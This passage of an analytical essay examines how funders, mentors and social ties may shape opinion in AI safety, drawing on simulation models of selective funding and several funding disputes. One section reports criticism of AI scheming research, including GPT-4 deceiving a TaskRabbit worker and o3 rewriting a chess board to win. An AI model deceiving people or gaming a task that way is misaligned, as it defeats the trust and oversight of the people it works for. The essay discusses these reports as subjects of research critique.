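The model, which they adapted from one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, has 20 researchers who repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B. In the drug case, A is withholding the drug and B is prescribing it. A succeeds 50% of the time and B 45%, but the researchers don't know this. Each round has three steps:

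1. Every researcher tries whichever action they currently think is better. Some run more trials than others, from 50 to 100 per round.
2. They all update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They use their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.
3. With a probability of 2%, one randomly chosen researcher leaves and a newcomer takes the empty place. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies an existing researcher's method. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the one copied.

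Researchers also differ in method. Two doctors can give the same drug and count different things as a success, so each researcher has their own success rates for A and B. Holman and Bruner drew these at random from normal distributions centred on the true rates, 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B. The variance of the distributions, σ², measures how diverse the methods are. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, about 24% of researchers would start with a method that makes B look better than A, and would honestly record more successes with the worse treatment.

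Now add a company that sells B. It funds researcher i if

p_B(i) > p_B + T

Here p_B(i) is the success rate that researcher i's method gives for B, p_B is the true rate of 0.45, and T is a threshold. With T at 0.03, the company funds anyone whose method shows B succeeding more than 48% of the time. Funded researchers can each run F extra trials per round, but they keep the same method and updating rule, so the money can't corrupt them.

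With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of researchers would qualify, or five or six of the 20. Suppose that five do, and that everyone would run 75 trials without the company's help:

| Extra trials (F) | Trials per funded researcher | Share of all trials run by the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25% |
| 20 | 95 | 30% |
| 100 | 175 | 44% |

The last column is also roughly the chance that a newcomer will copy one of the five. So the community sees more of the results the company likes, and more newcomers learn the methods that produce them.

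Holman and Bruner ran the model many times and recorded what proportion of researchers ended up choosing A, the better action. Even with no company money (F = 0), this proportion fell as methods became more diverse, and many runs with moderate diversity ended with everyone choosing B. The community did worse at F = 20 and worse still at F = 100. Because diversity does some damage by itself, a fair measure of the company's effect compares funded and unfunded communities with equally diverse methods.

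If everyone uses the same method, the company has no effect. Each researcher's rate for B is exactly 0.45, which is below the cutoff of 0.48, so nobody qualifies for funding. Even if the company gave someone 100 extra trials, that person would only produce more accurate evidence, and newcomers would learn the same method from anyone they copied.

In the model, agreement arises partly because researchers change their minds. Unfunded researchers revise their beliefs when they see their colleagues' results, which are skewed by who got the money. Under the definitions used here, that is a form of influence, though an honest one. Selection in the strict sense happens only when the field's membership changes. Holman and Bruner didn't measure the two effects separately.

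Strict selection can still greatly shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a field's mentors favour a pause in AI development and half oppose it, and a funder gives the opponents enough money for each to take twice as many fellows as each supporter takes. If every mentor picks fellows who already agree with them, and the fellows become the next mentors, opponents of a pause will make up 67% of the next generation, 80% of the one after and 89% of the one after that.

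### Why a second funder can make the bias worse

Holman and Bruner tested an obvious remedy by adding a public agency, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, that doesn't care which action wins. In one version, the agency used a simple measure of merit and supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials per round. This made the community less likely to settle on A.

This is because the company's money helps the researchers it favours look productive. Suppose a researcher who would run 60 trials unaided runs 80 with the company's money. That researcher also wins the agency's support, while a colleague who runs 70 trials without company money gets no funding from either. Unaided output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so about half of the researchers without company money pass the agency's test, compared with about 90% of those with it.

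In the other version, the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for. Both researchers in the example would then miss the threshold, and company funding would no longer help researchers get public funding. With this rule, the community became much more likely to choose the better action. The heart research may have needed such a rule, since many of the industry-funded cardiologists also had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

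New funders of AI safety could easily repeat the agency's mistake. If they judge applicants by their number of papers, staff or former fellows, they will favour groups that an earlier funder made large. Two funders could then decide independently and still choose the same groups. Funders could reduce the problem by asking what each group had achieved with the money it had, though public grant lists often don't show a group's total funding.

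### A funder that has to learn

The company in this model knows exactly what success rate each researcher's method will produce, which no real funder does. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) suspected that this knowledge might explain the whole result. They also doubted that an independent agency could tell which work to ignore, because researchers often disclose their financial interests poorly.

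Their own model has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. The company starts out knowing nothing about them. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a result it likes, and less likely after one it doesn't. It learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund. Half the time it chooses at random, so it can discover useful scientists it would otherwise miss.

The scientists are testing a true hypothesis that the company wants them to reject. Their studies support it 55% of the time on average, but the rate varies with each scientist's method. In every round, each scientist adds up all the funded results for and against the hypothesis, factors in their own starting opinion, and believes whichever side is ahead.

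The company could still mislead the community, and more easily when methods were diverse. With enough diversity, it could move most scientists to the false conclusion. If some methods support the truth only 40% of the time, the company can find the scientists who use them and keep paying them. It would gain nothing by switching scientists if every method supported the truth 55% of the time, because an unwelcome result would then be bad luck.

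This is good evidence that the bias doesn't depend on a funder with perfect knowledge. It doesn't depend on newcomers either, since each scientist keeps the same method throughout. For that reason, the model shows only how selective funding can skew the evidence that people see, and doesn't test what happens when funded groups train their successors.

A second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the company. The company then needed a more diverse community to shift opinion in its favor, and the scientists usually reached the truth, though more slowly and not in every run. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that real funders could hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. In their simulation, however, either funder could support as many scientists as it liked, so a lottery with a small budget would probably have less effect.

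Outside the simulations, selection is harder to isolate. Reviews of drug research find that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often than independent trials do, even though their methods score at least as well on standard checks. Selection could explain this, but so could comparing a new drug with a badly chosen dose of an old one, or leaving bad results unpublished. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) extends the idea to technology companies, using the soda industry as an example. Reviews by researchers it funds are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. This doesn't imply that any of the researchers were dishonest.

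### The argument applied to AI safety

Someone who thinks that selection produced much of the agreement in AI safety could argue as follows:

1. People interested in AI risk already held different views before the large grants began.
2. Funders give more money to people with some of these views than to people with others.
3. Funded groups train and hire a large share of the next generation, who tend to resemble them.
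4. Therefore the favoured views become more common over time, even if no grant or mentor changes anyone's mind.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for the same view. If people disagreed about research methods, but funders chose by politics and mentors passed on something else, the premises don't support it.

#### Views before the money

The first premise looks right for research methods. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned philosophically about machines far more capable than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of their worries into five problems for machine-learning researchers. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had been scientific advisers to Holden Karnofsky. When Open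 Philanthropy made AI safety a priority that year, it could choose between people who preferred theory and people who preferred experiments.

The premise is weaker for the belief that AI is dangerous. Most organisations in the field in 2016 already took the danger seriously, so a funder choosing among them could not have made that belief much more common. But the academics in Field's survey were much less worried, so a funder could make worry more common among AI researchers as a whole by paying worried people to work on AI.

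The balance between methods could also have changed without funders' influence. Language models gave experimenters real systems to study, which theorists had lacked when they began. If the theorists' share of the field has fallen since 2016, funders may have caused this, or they may have noticed the same opportunity as researchers did.

#### Refusals

The second premise is the most disputed, and much of the evidence comes from groups that did not get money. PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave "nonsensical reasons" for rejecting the idea in 2023, and that its real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests.

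Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic. As Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes, Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and now works there. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors. These ties could have given Open Philanthropy a motive, but Elmore's post offers no direct evidence that it acted on one.

PauseAI US (2024) reported that it had received several early "speculation grants" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing in the main round, which left it with only enough money to last until the end of the year. Readers discussed whether the refusal reflected weak work or a conflict of interest, since Jaan Tallinn, who pays for many of the fund's grants, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. One replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on the grants.

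The early grants suggest that the fund did not object to a pause in principle. Elmore later named this fund and the Future of Life Institute among the group's supporters, and one individual gave $90,000 in response to the 2024 appeal. The group has raised money despite its views, though they may have limited how much it gets and from whom.

Funders may also have had doubts about the work. One reader of the appeal was confident that the group could run protests but asked why anyone should expect its organiser to be good at lobbying. The organiser answered that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices during earlier environmental campaigns and 16 congressional offices since moving to Washington that August. A grantmaker who wanted a pause could have found this record encouraging or thin. A reader of Elmore's later post observed that a refusal can mean anything from strong opposition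 to just missing the cut.

Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in November 2024 that the organisation declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He was defending his own employer, but his other posts make it less likely that he would turn a group away for being too pessimistic. In one, he urges people who think superintelligence would kill everyone to argue this "loudly and repeatedly", because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

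The same post also argues that most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. A grantmaker who believes this will honestly rate a proposal for street protests below one for quiet policy work. So if funders judged the work weak because they doubt that protests achieve much, they were both assessing merit and selecting for a view about strategy.

A group that has been refused support can then look weaker as a result. Elmore complains that effective altruists stayed away from the protests and afterwards cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the strategy. Holman and Bruner's public agency made a similar mistake when it counted company-funded trials. Elmore's complaint is fair if more support would have made the protests much bigger, but nobody has shown that it would.

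Thomas Larsen's Center for AI Policy is a useful comparison because it called for strict regulation but not for street protests. It closed in 2025 after several funders turned it down. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas but had doubts about its political skills and lobbying record. Former staff have admitted the organisation hired too fast. These are ordinary reasons to refuse a grant. But the email contained no scores, so outsiders can't check whether a research institute with an equally mixed record would have been funded.

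Grantmakers' backgrounds could also have influenced these decisions. The center's former director estimated that the big funders' AI safety teams had nearly four people with a research background for every one with political experience. People tend to recognise good work more easily when they have done that kind of work themselves, so these teams could have favoured research over campaigning even if nobody on them objected to campaigners' views.

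PauseAI, a separate international organisation, argued in 2026 while seeking funding that movement-building is valuable and badly neglected. Neglect alone doesn't show why funders stayed away. They may dislike the idea of a pause, doubt that mass movements help, see few capable applicants, or lack the time to look. The title of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that a group can go without funding because nobody was free to assess it.

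The clearest case of selection by view concerns party politics. In a discussion with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team recommended such work to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money, of which millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions. Habryka replied that the other donors rejected most recommendations and that the policy discouraged people from starting groups to do this work. If the policy did discourage them, the shortage of good proposals could be a result of selection.

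Habryka makes a broader claim in the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He believes that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that from then on Open Philanthropy supported only projects that were both good and obviously safe for that reputation. His organization, Lightcone, lost its funding from this source, so he has inside knowledge but also a grievance. Such a policy would select for respectability rather than for any belief about AI. It would still change the balance of opinion if respectable groups tended to hold different views from other groups, which seems likely on questions such as whether to shut AI companies down.

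Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Its grants have also supported both sides of disputes over research methods. This rules out a strict requirement that grantees share the funder's beliefs, but not a preference for those who do. If supporters of quiet policy work were twice as likely to get a grant as equally capable campaigners, the funder could have hundreds of dissenting grantees and still reshape the field.

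A funder could use its own files to measure how much it favors groups with certain views. It could remove each group's name and policy aims from old applications, then ask outside assessors to score them only on how well the group had used its money. If 30% of groups with middling scores had received grants overall, but only 10% of the middling groups that wanted a pause in AI development, that would be good evidence that the funder selected by view. Equal rates would be strong evidence against it. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison.

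#### Who trains the newcomers

The third premise is well supported where jobs and fellowships depend on grants. Funders pay for much of the training, and alumni often go to work at organisations like their mentors'. Funders sometimes choose the recruiters as well. When Open Philanthropy closed its capacity-building team's programme for university groups, it passed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, which it considered to have a strong team and track record. Many students first meet the subject through such groups, so the choice of Kairos could affect who enters the field years later.

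In some ways selection should be stronger in AI safety than in Holman and Bruner's model. In the model, unfunded researchers still run 50 to 100 trials per round and can train newcomers, whereas a non-profit without grants may have to close, as the Center for AI Policy did. The model also assigns newcomers random beliefs, but the beliefs of MATS applicants are not random, and admission may filter for their opinions about risk.

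In the model, though, newcomers copy a method and form their own beliefs from the evidence. If AI safety works the same way, training should produce shared methods more reliably than shared opinions about how likely catastrophe is or whether a pause is wise. That fits with the field's leaders giving widely varying risk estimates and its subcommunities using different methods.

AI companies train and pay many researchers without philanthropic money, and campaign groups find volunteers through protests, local meetings and online chat. A grantmaker's preferences could therefore shape the professional non-profits quite strongly but have much less effect on the rest of the field.

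The three premises have the most support on political strategy. People disagreed about whether to campaign for a pause, there are signs that funders preferred quieter work, and the main fellowships train far more researchers and policy analysts than protesters. The case for selection is much weaker for research methods, because Coefficient Giving supports many rival ones. It is weakest for the belief that AI is dangerous, because nearly everyone in the field held that belief from the start.

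### A funder that wants the truth

The main difference between the two cases is that drug companies profit when doctors believe in their drugs, whether or not the drugs work, while a philanthropist who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing from a false belief about how to do it. This could reverse the conclusion. If a funder in Holman and Bruner's model supported the researchers with the most accurate methods, they would run more trials and train more newcomers, and the community should settle on the better action more often. Selection would then produce agreement by spreading good methods.

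How far the difference applies depends on the funder, since one with a stake in an AI company may have mixed motives.

Good motives are not enough, because the funder also has to know which methods are accurate. A company only needs to know whether a result helps its sales, which it can see at once. A philanthropist who wrongly believes that protests are useless will refuse the same groups as one who wants to protect an investment, with the same effect on the field. Coefficient Giving seems to recognise this danger, since it has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots".

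Cardiologists eventually found their mistake by counting deaths in a trial. AI safety has no equivalent, since nobody can run the next twenty years with and without a pause in AI development and compare the results. Funders can check smaller things, such as whether an evaluator's tests predicted how a model behaved after release, but they can learn much less about whether they chose the right strategy. They may never find out what the groups they refused would have achieved.

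Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's learning company had the same blind spot, because it learned only about the scientists it funded. When it stopped making random choices, it committed too early to scientists who had looked promising in the first few rounds, and it failed to reach its goal. A funder seeking the truth could make the same error and correct it in the same way, by giving some of its money at random to competent applicants it would normally refuse. This would be fairly cheap for small research projects but riskier for lobbying, because a badly run campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue and make every other group's work harder.

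## Influence and dependence: how funders and mentors can change what people say

Selection can make a field agree without anyone in it changing their mind, whereas influence changes people's opinions. Dependence is the degree to which a group could not continue financially if one funder withdrew.

Influence and dependence can each exist without the other. A charity that gets 90% of its budget from one foundation is very dependent, but its staff may hold the same views as before the first grant and state them publicly. A fellow who adopts a mentor's outlook over three months may never receive any money from that mentor. The two overlap when a group keeps quiet because it can't afford to lose a grant. Its staff's views haven't changed, but someone who only read their publications might conclude that they agreed with the funder. A second funder could free this group to speak, but wouldn't reverse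 the change in the fellow's views.

### Choosing topics that get money

A funder can change what a field studies without changing anyone's beliefs. A researcher who would be equally happy working on either of two problems will choose the one that comes with a salary.

The best-known complaint about this kind of influence in AI safety is Dan Hendrycks's remark on mechanistic interpretability, which was milder than Transformer's account of it. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write that the attention the field gets "should be helped or harmed by its track record" and should not depend mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This implies that company leaders and grantmakers have had a lot of influence over that attention. But Hendrycks and Hiscott give no data on grants and don't identify anyone who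 changed topic because of one.

Most of the article is about the track record. One method maps the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In another study, a neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tried a different dataset. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activity into a few understandable parts, after disappointing results. If the record is as poor as Hendrycks and Hiscott think, something other than results must have kept people interested.

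Money may explain the growth in interest, but the article also suggests that people who go into AI research tend to be mathematically inclined and may like the idea of a complete, mechanistic explanation. Their taste could have increased interest with or without grants. Hendrycks also works on representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons, so he isn't a neutral judge of where the money should go.

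Students have also pushed for interpretability research. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why academics took it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If students wanted the topic before funders paid for it, the funders followed a trend more than they created one. Comparing grant dates with fellowship application dates could show which came first.

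Training programmes also limit what newcomers can study. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that for the summer 2023 cohort, MATS's leadership chose mentors partly by how much it expected their research to reduce catastrophic risk. Because money was short, the leadership also decided how many fellows each mentor could take. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. An applicant who wanted to study something that no mentor worked on had to change topic or go elsewhere. MATS tried to support a range of "research bets", including some that might fail, so it probably narrowed the field less than a programme with a single agenda would have.

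A funder's known opinions can also affect how applicants argue. A member of MIRI recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that the views of two colleagues, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were representative of the organisation, so MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views and address them if it wanted money. Carlsmith had put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%, far below what MIRI's leaders believed. This is one person's memory of a conversation, and MIRI did not adopt the lower figure, but it illustrates how an applicant could learn to argue from a funder's premises without accepting them.

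### Silence about a funder's errors

The most detailed account of alleged pressure comes from research on existential risk, which overlaps with AI safety and shares some of its funders. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a paper criticising what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach". They thought this approach built moral values into the analysis of risk, and they argued for more democracy.

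Cremer and Kemp write in a forum post that their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) went through 28 versions and that about 20 or more people reviewed it. They say some reviewers tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, said in private that researchers who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. They say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the disagreements.

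Several people with influence over grants replied to the post. One promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision. Another wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The person running EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, was interested in paying for critiques.

Cremer agreed that the fears about Open Philanthropy seemed unfounded, and said her own experience with its staff suggested the opposite of what people feared. She thought the problem might come from people with power over junior researchers' jobs and funding, who believed that Open Philanthropy would punish criticism and acted on that belief.

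If she is right, a funder can cause silence without wanting it or even knowing about it. A research director might see a 5% chance that a critical paper will cost the institute a $2 million grant. The expected loss is $100,000, so the director may well advise the author to drop the paper. If the author does, nobody learns whether the funder would have been happy to renew the grant anyway.

Outsiders can't check much of the story because Cremer and Kemp protected the privacy of the people who objected. It is unclear, for example, whether "tried to prevent" means threats or strongly worded advice. One reader thought the paper asserted more than it argued and that this caused most of the hostility. Another pointed out that Cremer's institute had received regular grants from Open Philanthropy, while Kemp's was not in Open Philanthropy's grants database and so had no funding from it to lose. The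 case is good evidence that people were afraid, but weak evidence that any funder would have punished them.

Readers also disagreed about how funders should treat their critics. One argued that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another thought funders should never require agreement with their views. Both might accept a rule that funders judge the rigour of an argument and ignore its conclusion. This rule is hard to follow, because a funder who thinks a conclusion is wrong will often think the argument for it is weak.

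Other critics of effective altruism, when asked for more examples, have replied that a chilling effect leaves few because it keeps people from publishing their criticism. That is true, but there would also be few examples if nobody had anything to fear. Asking researchers directly would be more useful. When McCrabb and colleagues surveyed principal authors whose studies were cited in a medical review, 18% of the 104 who answered said that funders had tried to influence the publication of results. A similar anonymous survey of AI safety grantees could also ask whether they had ever held back a criticism without anyone asking them to.

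Open Philanthropy has paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One winning essay argued that "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real goals during training, has less than a 1% chance of arising by default.

The prizes are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to hear objections to their beliefs about AI. They are weaker evidence about how Open Philanthropy would treat a grantee who criticised its grantmaking, because a grantee usually has to apply again, unlike a prizewinner, who keeps the money whatever happens.

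### Learning a mentor's outlook

Mentors can change what people think even without funding them. In the summer 2023 MATS cohort, 61% of fellows said at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. About a quarter had "total creative control" over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or received a project, and the rest were in between.

Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that fellows may hide problems from mentors, because mentors judge whether fellows should progress. MATS therefore kept its coaching staff separate from anyone who evaluated fellows. A fellow who doubted the mentor's whole research agenda would have the same reason to say nothing.

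MATS accepted 25 of the 33 people who applied for its extension, based mainly on their mentors' endorsements, the grades for their research plans and whether they had found outside funding. Each plan had to explain how the fellow's work would reduce a particular AI risk, and many fellows reused parts of their plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. One of the fund's grantmakers also ran a workshop at MATS on how the fund made decisions. A fellow who wanted to continue therefore had to persuade a mentor and a funder at about the same time.

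But mentors disagree with each other, which limits how uniform they could make the field. Hendrycks and Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in mechanistic interpretability, were both mentors in that cohort. If fellows simply adopted their mentors' views, Hendrycks's fellows and Nanda's would have left MATS disagreeing more than when they arrived.

The shared part of the curriculum was also fairly weak. MATS offered all fellows discussion groups on a common alignment course, but about 25% attended none of the four sessions and only about 15% attended all four. Some mentors told their fellows to give the course low priority. On this evidence, mentoring is more likely to create agreement within a stream than across a cohort.

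In its main published results for the cohort, MATS compares the obstacles that fellows faced at the start and the end, and reports that fellows rated their breadth of knowledge 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale. These results do not include a before-and-after survey of fellows' beliefs about AI risk. Fellows could learn a great deal about rival research agendas without changing their opinion of any of them. The alumnus who most valued absorbing experienced researchers' outlook probably did change their mind about something, but one comment does not show how common this is.

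### Living among people who agree

Friends and colleagues can also change people's beliefs without paying or teaching them. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who live with and date others in the field, and socialise with them online. In a group like this, someone may hear the same argument every week and rarely meet anyone who rejects it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines what this might do to research. Its 12 authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute, compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and is famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded impressive moments without working out how often she would produce such combinations by chance.

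Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was at first enthusiastic about teaching sign language to apes, recorded every exchange between trainers and his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. After he published his results, funders pulled out of the whole field of ape language research.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on scheming has similar risks. The tight-knit group behind most of the papers had already argued that very powerful AI could arrive soon, and sincerely worried researchers may read too much into behaviour that fits their worries. The paper makes four criticisms of the research:

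- Many claims rest on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- Many studies lack proper comparisons. One told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that it did, which may only show that models follow instructions.
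- The theory is often unclear. If a model with two conflicting instructions wavers between them, researchers may call this resisting shutdown in one story, but nobody would worry if the instructions were about recommending desserts.
- Researchers use words such as "pretending" that imply more about a model's mind than the results support.

They also recognise stronger evidence. For example, they accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated often in a study of chess, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, when these could just have been bad moves. They say they want better research because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

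These are fair criticisms of studies published by mid-2025, but they don't show that social ties caused the weaknesses. New fields often begin with anecdotes, and as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the primary studies they cite had been through formal peer review. A better test would be to give the same transcripts to researchers inside and outside the community, without revealing who ran the experiments, and see whether the insiders found more scheming.

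The paper is some evidence that the community can tolerate criticism. It came from an institute that does AI safety research, but the British government funds that institute, so publishing the paper did not risk a philanthropic grant. A researcher at a small non-profit might hesitate more to follow Terrace's example if a negative result could end everyone's funding, including their own.

### Evaluators with ties to the companies they judge

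An evaluator's criticism is most informative when the evaluator had a reason to stay quiet. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, has such a reason when it rates Anthropic. According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method.

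SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so it is very unlikely that Tallinn's money bought silence. However, Anthropic still ranked first among the companies, and we don't know what score an unconnected evaluator would have given it. If that score were 1.3, SaferAI's ratings would be too generous despite being critical.

METR has tried to avoid the problem by refusing some kinds of money. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR could still accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together provided less than half of its funding.

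In early 2026, METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. In practice it had generally been stricter, turning down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on them for access to their models. METR, for example, uses a significant amount of free access of this kind in its evaluations and research. Companies grant access for testing voluntarily, so an evaluator may worry that harsh findings will make its next evaluation impossible.

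The rule also covers companies' employees but not their investors. METR accepts money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much of which comes from Tallinn. The rule can't remove personal ties either. METR's technical staff now include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research.

METR has continued to review companies' work in public. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and details of the recommendations it had made to OpenAI about testing an openly released model.

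Epoch AI's *Support us* says it gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies, including Google. Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI on donations from AI company employees.

Some people disclose a conflict of interest and leave readers to judge it. Karnofsky edited a post to state that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in Anthropic and also has equity in OpenAI. He did not give the amount, and said he had not meant to claim that his views were unaffected by the conflict. Readers can make some allowance for it, but they can't know how much to make.

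### Keeping one funder to a minority of the budget

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. A group that achieves this can lose its main funder and still keep more than half its income. Policy groups have another reason to diversify, because politicians may judge them by their donors. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

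This target has an odd side effect. Suppose a group won't let its main funder provide more than a share *c* of its budget. If it raises *R* from everyone else, the most it can accept from the main funder is:

M = R × c / (1 − c)

If a group limits its main funder to 50% of its budget, every extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from the main funder, so the new donor's gift is in effect matched. With a limit of 40%, an extra dollar lets it accept 67 cents more. Coefficient Giving estimates the figure at about a dollar, which suggests that its grantees' limits are usually close to 50%.

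The match only works if the main funder wants to give more and only the limit prevents it. The match also works in reverse. Suppose a group gets $3 million from its main funder and $3 million from others, and a donor who gives $1 million leaves. To keep the main funder's share at half, the group has to turn away $1 million from that funder too, and its budget falls from $6 million to $4 million. The limit makes the group less dependent on its main funder, but it also makes losing any other donor more damaging. Most groups would probably exceed their limit for a year before they cut that deeply.

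A funder's share of a group's budget also doesn't fully measure the group's dependence, because savings matter too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The article's funding totals for the wider field are inconsistent, but these two figures come from Redwood's public accounts. Redwood kept working and spent $2.9 million in 2024, while its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At its 2024 rate of spending, the remaining $6.5 million would last a little over two years. A group with the same funders but only one month of savings would have had to be much more careful about whom it offended.

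### The groups that lost Good Ventures' support

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the work. In a post about the announcement, Alexander Berger apologised to the affected grantees on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He also said Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had wanted to explore. A reader of *An update from Good Ventures* said the areas they knew about were wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing.

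In the discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz said he felt responsible for grantees he did not have time to know, and that some of the work had downsides for others as well as for him. He worried, for example, that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious, Terminator-like machines. He preferred to forgo some potential value rather than keep that responsibility. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure argued that this amounted to a blacklist of particular methods and conclusions.

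Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on this money for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but several other projects had no secure funding. It also found some new money for research on digital minds, but no long-term commitments. It looked for other donors for the same subjects. The withdrawal put the research at risk, but there is no sign that it changed the organisation's view of whether the research mattered.

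Lightcone also lost its support. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that the overall portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) introduces a podcast episode from May 2025 in which he was still criticising both. About a year later, Moskovitz still made his tentative pledge to Habryka's Lightcone Commons. So a person can criticise a funder harshly and still attract money from the same fortune, at least if they are well known and have other backers.

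These two cases do not show what happened to everyone who lost funding. A junior researcher who quietly moved from digital minds to a better-funded topic would not appear in them. The cases also do not show what Lightcone's staff would have said if the grants had continued. Habryka might have been just as critical, or he may have spoken more freely once he had no grant to lose.

### How to separate influence from selection

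Suppose a survey finds that former fellows worry more about AI than rejected applicants do. The fellowship may have made them more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to get in. Assigning places by lottery would settle the question, but few programmes would want to choose fellows that way. Researchers could instead compare applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected, which is close to a lottery.

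Imagine a fellowship that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Someone with 69 and someone with 70 may differ only because one assessor was in a better mood. If the programme surveys enough people just above and just below the line, the two groups should be alike on average, except that one of them attended the fellowship. Here are some invented answers to a question about the probability of an AI catastrophe:

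| Group | Average when applying | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 14% | 16% |
| All fellows | 26% | 32% |
| Applicants just below the line | 20% | 22% |
| Fellows just above the line | 20% | 25% |

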